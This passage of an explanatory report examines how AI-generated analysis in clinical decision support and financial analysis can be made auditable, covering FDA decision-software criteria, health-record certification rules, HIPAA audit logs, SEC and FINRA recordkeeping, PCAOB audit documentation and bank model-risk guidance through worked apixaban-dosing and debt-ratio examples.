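# Auditability of AI-generated analysis in clinical decision support and financial analysis

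## What makes an AI-generated analysis auditable?

An AI-generated analysis is auditable if someone who did not produce it can later establish what it was based on, how it was produced and who approved it. Hospitals and financial firms now use language models to summarise patient records, recommend actions and analyse company filings. In medicine, such a tool is a form of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. In a bank, it may fall under model risk management, the bank's procedures for documenting, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. The output often cites the underlying records, so a reader can check a figure quickly, but an auditor usually needs more than the figure. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to make decisions and processes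 traceable and open to inspection across a system's whole life cycle.

### Language models, retrieval and citations

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and picks one at random from the most likely. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, explains that the same question can therefore get a different answer on a second run. An unlikely draw can also produce a false statement. The model stores what it learned in training as billions of numerical parameters, none of which a reader can check as they would a document.

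Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to use when it answers a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method and listed the provenance of a model's answers among the field's open problems. A typical system today splits the documents into passages and indexes them. It then finds the passages that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from this combined text, though it may also draw on what it learned in training.

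A citation in an AI-generated answer links a statement to a document or passage. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers, sorts systems by whether their evidence is a whole document, a paragraph or a sentence. A link to one line of a balance sheet leaves the checker with much less work than a link to a 300-page annual report. The model may write the citation itself, or other software may add it afterwards, so a citation does not show whether the model used the passage.

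### Two examples

An assistant built into a hospital's record system might suggest that a doctor consider the lower dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The patient is 82 years old, weighs 71 kg and has a serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.6 mg/dL. The assistant cites the laboratory result and the drug's label.

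The suggestion fits the label. *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the labelling approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends 5 mg twice daily for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, and 2.5 mg twice daily for those who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or more, body weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the age and creatinine criteria but not the weight criterion.

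Now take an analyst at a bank who is reviewing a company that wants to borrow. An assistant reads the company's annual report and states that net debt is 3.0 times EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. It cites the report. The figures, in billions of dollars, are 4.2 of debt, 0.6 of cash and 1.2 of EBITDA:

(4.2 − 0.6) / 1.2 = 3.0

### What an auditor may want to trace

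| Object of tracing | Apixaban suggestion | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Age, weight and creatinine in the chart; text of the label | Debt, cash and EBITDA in the filing |
| Rule or calculation | At least two of the three criteria | Net debt divided by EBITDA, with a definition of each term |
| System configuration | Model version, instructions and retrieval settings when the doctor saw the suggestion | The same, at the time of the credit review |
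| Human decision | The doctor's order, and the hospital's approval of the assistant | The analyst's sign-off, and the bank's approval of the assistant |

A citation covers only the source data, and to be useful it has to identify the particular test and its date, because creatinine changes over time. If a newer test showed 1.4 mg/dL, the patient would meet one criterion instead of two, and the label would call for the full dose. A link to the whole chart would be consistent with either dose.

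A link to the label takes the doctor to the dosing rule but doesn't show whether the assistant applied it. The assistant might have counted the criteria or copied the dose from an earlier note, and the citations could look identical. The citations also don't show what the assistant left out. Under the same label, a patient on 5 mg who starts a drug such as itraconazole or ritonavir needs half the apixaban dose, and a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. If the 82-year-old takes itraconazole, the suggestion conflicts with the label even though the laboratory result is real and the cited passage on dose reduction is accurate.

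The debt ratio has a similar weakness. Companies often publish an adjusted EBITDA that leaves out restructuring costs and other items. If the adjusted figure is 1.2 and the unadjusted one is 1.0, the ratio is 3.0 or 3.6, depending on which figure is used. An analyst who counts a further 0.6 of lease liabilities as debt gets 3.5 with the adjusted figure. The ratio can therefore be disputed even when every input is cited correctly, and it may not appear anywhere in the filing. The analyst can recalculate it only if the assistant has shown the inputs and their definitions.

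Configuration is harder to see from outside. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, lists its parts as the source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. The other parts can change while the code stays the same. If a hospital edits the assistant's instructions, the assistant may give a different suggestion for the same chart, with the same two citations. Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems, and found none that by default records a fingerprint computed from the contents of the configuration. Of the 27 platforms that serve models and agents, 16 number their versions by default, but a version number is only a label, and the name a live system uses to call a version can later point to a different one.

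People make decisions about a clinical assistant at two levels. A committee approves it for use in the clinic, and a doctor later accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which clinicians use an assistant to draft visit notes and some patients then get late follow-up of abnormal results. Investigators need to know which version was running, who approved its use beyond the first group of users, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unedited, which is evidence about whether anyone was checking them. To answer such questions, the paper proposes an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of who or what did which action to which data, kept so that an auditor can detect later changes. In many current deployments, according to the paper, this information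 is scattered across configuration files, vendor documents and email threads.

### Who reads the evidence

Before signing the order, a doctor choosing a dose needs to know whether the creatinine is current and whether the chart contains any reason against the suggested dose. A full configuration record would get in the way. A hospital reviewer or regulator investigating a bleed six months later does need that record, including the model version and the approvals, and can spend days on it. The patient wants to know in plain words why the dose changed. In finance, the analyst, the bank supervisor and the borrower have much the same respective needs.

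Guidance in both fields says that different audiences need different kinds of explanation. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with its Canadian and British counterparts, lists clinicians, patients, administrators, payers and governing bodies as audiences, and says that some need plain language and others technical detail. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) starts with the question "explainable to whom?" It says regulators need traceable documentation, portfolio managers need quick visual explanations of what drove a result, and retail customers need simple reasons they can act on.

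A counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, is one form of reason that suits the person affected. Suppose the bank lends only up to 2.5 times EBITDA and refuses the company, which has EBITDA of $1.2 billion and net debt of $3.6 billion. The limit is $3.0 billion, so the bank could tell the company that it would have qualified with $0.6 billion less debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider such statements more suitable for laypeople than a technical account. A supervisor would learn little from this one about how the bank tests its models. The law in each sector determines which explanations each of these readers has a right to.

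### Traceability, explainability and reproducibility

Traceability is the ability to follow a statement back to the data, calculation, model version and human decision behind it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a broader definition that includes how and why a system was created, so that a reviewer can connect how it works to the goals of those who govern it. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, also trace a decision forward to its effects on other systems and actions. Tracing forward matters if an analyst pastes a wrong debt ratio into a credit memo and a colleague uses the memo to price a loan.

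Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for an output in terms that its user, or the person affected, can understand. Regulators define the term differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US agencies define it as how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs, whereas the OECD, an intergovernmental body, focuses on what the people affected can understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves distinguish explainability (why the model produced an output) from interpretability (how its inner workings arrived at it), and note that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two terms the other way round.

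Reproducibility means that the same input and configuration produce the same output. An organisation can have reproducibility without traceability, or traceability without reproducibility, though the two are easily confused. A hospital that stored the chart data, the configuration, the suggestion and the doctor's order can trace what happened to the 82-year-old even if a second run recommends 5 mg. An engineer who removes the random draw may get the same answer on every run, but the decision can't be traced if nobody recorded what the doctor saw and did.

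A plausible explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its output, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the known limits of methods for explaining complex models. This is a reason to weigh explanations separately from records. Records are also limited, as Ojewale and colleagues concede, because an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### Trust and reliance

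A citation may also change what the professional does when making a decision. Research on this effect distinguishes trust from reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. An analyst can say she trusts an assistant greatly and still recompute every ratio, and a doctor with a full waiting room may follow advice from an assistant she distrusts.

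Lee and See consider trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Their example of poor calibration is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. With citations, it is more telling to test calibration case by case, by checking whether trust is higher when the output is correct and lower when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the corresponding behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

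An agreement rate doesn't show whether users can tell an assistant's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. One doctor accepts those 80. Another accepts 80 at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. Both agree with the assistant 80% of the time, but only the first rejects all its mistakes. Researchers still often use agreement as their measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. There is also little evidence on professionals. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and only two tested people with experience of the domain or of AI.

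Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. It leads to commission errors, where people follow an incorrect recommendation, and omission errors, where they miss something important because the system did not flag it (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct decision support cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than with no decision support. Checking citations does little to prevent omission errors, because the citations cover only what the assistant mentioned. The doctor in the apixaban case could check both links, find them accurate, and still overlook the itraconazole.

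## What must clinical decision software show the clinician?

US federal law has no single rule on what decision software must show a clinician. The most important provision gives developers an incentive to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, because doing so can keep the software outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device rules. A 2024 rule requires developers of certified health records to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply, but that duty ends on 28 December 2026. Older rules require hospitals to log activity in systems that hold patient data.

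### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a decision-support function is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. The purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as a heart monitor.
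2. The purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. The purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

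The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January, replacing a version from 6 January. It is not binding, so developers may take another approach that satisfies the statute. After notice and a comment period, the health secretary can withdraw the exclusion from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

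The first two criteria depend on the type of input. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, but continuous glucose monitor readings count as a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Software can qualify if it works from a radiologist's written findings, but not if it analyses the scan.

The third criterion covers advice to professionals only, so a function that advises patients or their carers is a device. The FDA also reads it as covering options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not a specific output or directive. Under that reading, a lot of software that gives one sensible answer would be a device, but in January 2026 the agency said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, including the fourth. One of its examples is software that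 recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

### Independent review of the basis

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide the software's intended use, its inputs, how it was developed and validated, and the relevant facts about the patient. The patient facts have to be in the output itself, but the other three can appear in either the software or its labelling, such as the instructions for use, so a clinician may never see them on screen.

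The statement of intended use names the professionals who should use the software and the patients it is for. The software can't be intended for critical, time-sensitive tasks, because the agency thinks a clinician would be unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that automation bias is stronger when action is urgent. For example, the enforcement policy can cover software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but not a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

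FDA staff explained this limit at an industry town hall on 11 March 2026, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. But some predictions of harm within 24 hours may pass the fourth criterion. Use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, because what matters is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for its output.

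The developer should identify the medical information the software needs as input, explain in plain language how to obtain it and why it is relevant, and set requirements for its quality. For example, the developer of a dosing tool might specify which weight measurement the tool uses and how old a laboratory result may be.

The account of development and validation is the most demanding item. It begins with a plain-language summary of the general approach, such as a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies), an expert panel or machine learning. The summary may also include the software's logic. The developer then describes the data so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients and whether development and validation used separate datasets. Last, the developer reports the results of clinical studies and identifies any patient groups for whom performance is untested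 or highly variable.

The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, based on their age and daily step count, and points out limitations such as days with no step data. The agency also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

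Clinicians should be able to identify, obtain and understand the sources. For a practice guideline, the software should give the date or version. For drug information, the agency asks developers to keep the content current, display the source prominently and give users a way to reach the latest text, such as a link to the drug-label database DailyMed. It also says recommendations should rest on inputs that include all material information.

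A screen that displayed all of this would be hard to use. The January guidance therefore adds advice to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making more detail available as appropriate. The developer decides what comes first, and may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

### The kidney-disease example

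The FDA applies its list to software for end-stage renal disease, which is kidney failure so severe that the patient needs dialysis or a transplant to survive. The software takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and shows the clinician treatment options based on practice guidelines.

The developer states the intended use, the users and the patient population. The decision is not time-critical, and the clinician has enough time and training to understand the guidelines. The developer identifies the inputs and sets data-quality requirements so the software can extract the relevant information from the record.

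The software also describes in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The developer names the guidelines, which must include enough information about how they were developed and the clinical studies behind the treatment options. For each patient, the output shows how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria for the options and whether any expected input was missing from the record.

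A kidney specialist could use this information, without seeing any code, to reject an option because the record lacks a test result or because the guideline relies on studies of much younger patients. The example is favourable, though, because the guidelines are available, the decision is unhurried and the software offers a list of options.

### The apixaban suggestion

The apixaban assistant from the previous section meets the first two criteria if it uses only chart entries, individual test results and the drug's approved label. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because it suggests one dose. The FDA's examples of non-device software include a function that recommends how to use a prescription drug for a disease in the patient's record, consistent with the current label. A suggestion to consider 2.5 mg fits that description. If the agency treated the dose as a specific treatment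 output, its enforcement policy might still apply, since the label supports only one dose for this patient. Either way, the assistant must also meet the fourth criterion.

The table applies the FDA's list to the assistant and compares the result with an answer that links only to the laboratory result and the label.

| Item | Assistant that follows the list | Two links alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Routine dosing by doctors and pharmacists for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Missing |
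| Inputs | Age, weight, creatinine with the date of the test, and current medicines | Creatinine only |
| Development and validation | How the assistant finds the values and applies the label, and how often it chose the correct dose in tests | Missing |
| Patient-specific information | Age 82 and creatinine 1.6 mg/dL meet two criteria; weight 71 kg does not meet the third; any interacting drug or missing medication list | Creatinine value, with no match to the criteria |
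| Sources | The label's revision date and a link to the current version | The label, perhaps an old version |

A full list of inputs would also deal with the itraconazole that the two links miss. If the assistant treated current medicines as a required input, its output would either name itraconazole or warn that the assistant had found no medication list. An assistant designed to ignore interacting drugs would conflict with the agency's advice against omitting material information.

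The developer could avoid overloading the doctor by putting the dose, the criteria and any drug interactions on the first screen and the test results behind a link. The doctor also has time to check this information when the prescription is routine. The assistant would be harder to defend if the developer marketed it for emergency decisions about patients who are already bleeding.

### Is it enough to cite a guideline?

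The account of development and validation is harder to write for software built on a language model, because the developer may be using another company's model without knowing what data it was trained on. Aneesh Deoras, acting director of the FDA division that assesses digital health technology, told a questioner at the town hall that a function using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis independently, and referred developers to the existing recommendations.

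Another question was what usability evidence would show this. Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations, although it may request information on usability testing if it doubts that a function meets the criterion. Developers therefore know the standard but not how much evidence would satisfy it. If unsure, they can ask the agency for a determination.

A developer might attach the relevant guideline to each recommendation without disclosing its model's training data or logic. The statute gives some support for treating this as enough, because it refers to the basis for the recommendations. A doctor who compares the guideline with the patient's record has arguably reviewed that basis without knowing how the model arrived at the answer. The FDA accepts alternative approaches, and Deoras did not make disclosure of training data a condition.

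The guidance, however, calls for adequate background information even when the software is complex or proprietary. In the kidney example, the developer describes how it built and validated the algorithm and also identifies the guidelines, so naming a guideline does not replace the description.

The argument that a citation is enough is stronger when the source fully determines the answer. For example, a doctor can work out the apixaban dose from the label, regardless of how the model reached its answer, if the output includes the patient's age, weight, creatinine and current medicines.

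A citation is weaker support when the output includes a judgement that the cited source does not contain. If the kidney software ranked treatments that the guideline only listed, the guideline would not explain why one came first. In an FDA example, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The developer explains the basis of the ranking, including how it selected the studies and how strong each one is, and the clinician also gets the warnings and contraindications from the current drug labels. A citation alone would leave out most of this information.

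The agency's list includes validation results even for apixaban. A developer could supply these without publishing the model's training data, by testing the assistant on charts where pharmacists have established the right dose and reporting the errors for each patient group. The guidance does not specify whether the description of "the data relied upon" should cover everything a general-purpose language model learned from. A developer that provides test results and shows how the patient matches the label has a reasonable argument that the assistant qualifies. One that provides only a link would be going against the agency's recommendations and would have to rely on the statute's broader wording.

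### Source attributes in certified health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so the requirements reach most of the market. HHS (2023) estimated that certified products supported the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

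In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule known as HTI-1, short for Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability, which included new requirements for decision support and predictive models. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users from January 2025. They covered:

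- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and population, with known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- plans for maintenance and monitoring

Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. The requirements cover AI-based systems that a developer supplies as part of certified health IT, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). So they would probably apply to an apixaban assistant that came with the record software, but not to one that the hospital bought separately and ran outside it.

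Source attributes describe a tool in general. They could help a hospital committee judge whether the developer had tested it on enough patients over 80, but a doctor could not use them to check whether it had used a particular patient's latest creatinine result. That information belongs in the patient-specific output that the FDA recommends.

### The HTI-5 repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). One of the revised criteria covers decision support, and under it developers will no longer have to provide source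 attributes for predictive tools, apply risk management to them, or keep the related information and practices up to date.

ONC's rule takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the requirements for source attributes and risk management end on 28 December 2026, so they are still part of the regulations in early December.

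ONC said it made the repeal because clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, often called model cards, while caring for patients, and because the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When it proposed the repeal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Pennic reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion in present value, or $108.1 million a year, for the whole rule, but does not show how much comes from dropping the model cards.

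The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health records, welcomed several of the changes while it was still evaluating the rule. It did not mention source attributes in its statement. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on source attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the main readers of this information were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who could use it before buying a tool and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's account.

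HHS justified the 2024 rule partly by saying that clinical users would be able to assess the algorithms, so clinicians' low use of the model cards counts against that justification. But low use is little evidence of whether a procurement committee needs the information, because a committee might read a model card once, before approving a tool that doctors then use thousands of times.

ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap. The blog Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and it regards the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum for them. The fourth device criterion narrows the gap somewhat, because developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to describe a tool's intended use, data and validation. But the FDA's list for that criterion does not include who paid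 for the tool or how the developer will monitor it after release, both of which were among the source attributes.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. The blog Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes at purchase and with every model update, to monitor performance themselves, and to record which outputs their staff override. It supports the last recommendation with figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The pilot concerns payment decisions, but a hospital could use the same kind of record to measure how often its doctors reject an assistant's suggestions.

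### Audit logs and HIPAA

The December 2025 proposal would also have removed the certification criterion for audit reports (Holland & Knight, 2026). Going by published accounts of the final rule, however, certified record software must still be able to produce audit reports. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, and Pennic also says that ONC preserved the basic requirements in this area.

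The hospital's own duty to keep and use logs comes from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its audit controls provision, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in information systems containing or using electronic protected health information (health data about identifiable people). The rule also requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. These duties extend to an AI assistant that uses patient charts.

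The audit-control provision does not specify what each log entry must contain. A hospital might record that a doctor opened the 82-year-old's chart at 10:02 and that the assistant's account retrieved the creatinine result a few seconds later. The hospital could use this log to detect an employee looking at a neighbour's chart without permission. But the log need not contain the suggested dose, the passages the assistant retrieved, the model version or the instructions in use, and it may not show whether the doctor read the suggestion.

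If the patient had a bleed six months later, an investigator could find the order for apixaban and proof that the assistant had read the chart, but no copy of what the assistant recommended. To keep that evidence, the hospital would have to store the assistant's output and configuration as well as the access log.

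## What records and reasons must financial firms produce?

No single rule requires US financial firms to make AI-generated analysis auditable. Securities rules specify which records brokers and investment advisers must keep, and an auditing standard sets out how a company's outside auditor must document its work. Banking guidance describes how banks should manage their models, and credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. The net debt ratio of 3.0 from the first section could appear in a broker's research note, an auditor's file or a bank's credit memo, and each firm would have to keep different evidence about it.

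### Records at brokers and advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve business records under Rule 17a-4. They must keep the communications they send and receive about their business, including internal memoranda, along with any approvals, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

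For about 25 years, a broker-dealer that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, a system that keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must include the identity of the person who took each action, where applicable, and must let the firm re-create the original record.

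Suppose an analyst at a broker-dealer publishes a research note that puts net debt at 3.0 times EBITDA, then changes the figure to 3.6 after switching to unadjusted EBITDA. Under the audit-trail alternative, the firm must be able to produce the first version and show when the figure changed and who changed it. But the trail starts with the stored note, so it doesn't show how the assistant arrived at 3.0 or which definition of EBITDA it used.

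Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, comes closer to traceability. For many communications with the public, it requires firms to keep information about the source of any statistical table, chart or graph. If the note includes a table of debt ratios, the firm needs a record of where the figures came from, and a citation to the right page of the annual report would supply much of that record.

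Investment advisers follow a different SEC rule, 204-2. They generally have to keep written communications about several subjects, including advice they have given or propose to give, for five years. An adviser who emails a client to recommend selling the company's bonds because of the ratio must keep the email. The rule requires advisers to protect electronic records from loss and alteration, but it doesn't require an unalterable format or the audit trail that brokers can use instead.

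FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. *GenAI*, a section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, explains that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If a firm uses generative AI for supervision, for example to screen research notes, its procedures may consider the model's reliability and accuracy.

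FINRA released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the report's section on generative AI is much longer than the previous year's. As of 5 December 2026, FINRA does not appear to have published a 2027 edition.

The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's member firms is "Summarization and Information Extraction", which means condensing long texts and pulling specific facts out of unstructured documents. The debt-ratio assistant does this. FINRA suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of both, tracking which model version was in use and when, and having people regularly check the outputs for errors or bias.

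These suggestions would help a supervisor. If a firm found that one version of its model had left lease liabilities out of debt, it could use the logs to find every analyst who got a ratio from that version. With only the published notes, it would have to recheck every note. But the suggestions are optional ("may include"), so a firm could choose another way to supervise its analysts.

FINRA is more worried about agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. It warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. An agent might download the annual report, take EBITDA from a table, adjust it for restructuring costs, compute the ratio and paste it into a draft note. The link in the note wouldn't show the adjustment. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to systems and data,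 and decide where a person should step in.

### Are prompts and drafts required records?

Neither SEC rule mentions prompts. The rules mainly concern communications, and it is disputed whether an exchange with a language model is one.

One argument for keeping prompts is that they can replace messages a firm would have had to keep. If the analyst had emailed a junior colleague to ask for the company's net debt ratio, the broker-dealer would have had to keep both the question and the answer as internal communications about its business. If the analyst asks an AI assistant instead and the firm doesn't keep the exchange, it has less evidence about the same work. The rule for advisers also refers to advice they propose to give, which could cover a generated recommendation that the adviser hasn't yet sent.

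The opposing argument is that nobody communicates with software. An analyst who types a formula into a spreadsheet or a query into a search engine isn't sending a message, and firms don't usually treat either as correspondence. Rule 17a-4 refers to communications sent and received, so on this reading the rule doesn't cover a draft that the analyst deletes without showing anyone. Keeping every prompt would also mean storing large amounts of discarded text, some of it containing customers' personal data.

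The second argument is persuasive for a private draft but weaker once the output reaches another person. If the analyst forwards the generated summary to a colleague, the email is an internal communication, whoever or whatever wrote the summary. If a supervisor approves it, the approval may also be a record. A prompt that nobody else sees is the hardest case, and it can be the most informative for an investigator. It might show, for instance, that the analyst asked the assistant to "use the EBITDA figure that gives the lowest ratio".

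FINRA's report lists recordkeeping among the rules that can apply when firms use generative AI. It suggests storing prompts and outputs for accountability and troubleshooting, but does not settle whether the recordkeeping rules require it. InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025) reads the report as pressing firms to clarify their business-record obligations, which leaves each firm to decide what it must keep.

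A firm can make that distinction only for tools it controls. Since 2021 the SEC has fined dozens of firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent from personal phones, and an analyst who pastes a draft into a personal chatbot account creates a similar gap in the firm's records. Debevoise & Plimpton recommends that firms consider training staff and giving them approved tools, partly to reduce such "off-channel" use. A firm can set how long an approved tool stores prompts and shorten that period if regulators later say that prompts aren't records.

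### Audit documentation

The rules for auditors focus on whether a stranger could follow the work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies and broker-dealers, sets them out in its standard AS 1215. The file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand:

- the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures
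- the evidence the auditor obtained and the conclusions they reached
- who did the work and who reviewed it, with the date of each

This is close to the definition of auditability at the start of this report. It also matters in practice for the debt ratio. Suppose the company's loan agreement lets the lenders demand early repayment if net debt rises above 3.25 times EBITDA. The auditor needs to know whether the company has exceeded that limit, because a breach could affect how it reports the debt and even whether it can stay in business. With the figures from the first section, the ratio is 3.0 if leases don't count as debt and 3.5 if they do.

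A file with only the assistant's sentence and a link to the annual report would fail the test. The new auditor couldn't tell which definition the loan agreement uses, whether anyone had applied it, or who had checked the answer. The file must contain the definition, each input with its source, the calculation, and the names of the people who prepared and reviewed it, with the dates they did so. If an auditor recalculates the ratio by hand and records the work, it matters little that an assistant produced the first version.

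Documentation matters more when a person can't repeat the work. An auditor might use a language model to extract the payment terms from 4,000 lease contracts. Nobody will reread them all, so the evidence that the lease total is reliable has to come from testing the extraction. The auditor could compare the model's output with a sample of contracts and record how they chose the sample, which errors they found and what they did about them. A later reader needs to understand why the auditor thought the results were good enough to use, but AS 1215 doesn't require the file to explain how the model works internally.

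The standard is also stricter than the securities rules in that the auditor must keep information about significant findings that contradicts the final conclusion. If a first run of the assistant gave 3.5, a second gave 3.0 and the auditor concluded that the company was within its limit, the auditor would probably have to keep the first result in the file, along with the reason for rejecting it. Once the file is complete, the auditor can add documents but not remove any, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

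Under the standard ISA (UK) 230, UK auditors must also document their work so that an experienced auditor new to the engagement could understand it. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, published its first guidance on AI in audits. The guidance works through an example of a hypothetical tool that flags unusual accounting entries, and it discusses how much documentation is proportionate for AI tools. It is for both the central teams that approve such tools and the auditors who use them, and it adds no new requirements. The FRC also reviewed the six largest firms and found that they generally did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Without such monitoring, a firm could document each use of a tool properly and still not know whether the tool improved its audits.

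### Model risk management at banks

From 2011, the main US guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter also issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Banks were expected to test the reasoning behind each model, monitor the model in use and compare its results with what later happened. They were also expected to have people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes challenge the model, a practice the guidance called "effective challenge".

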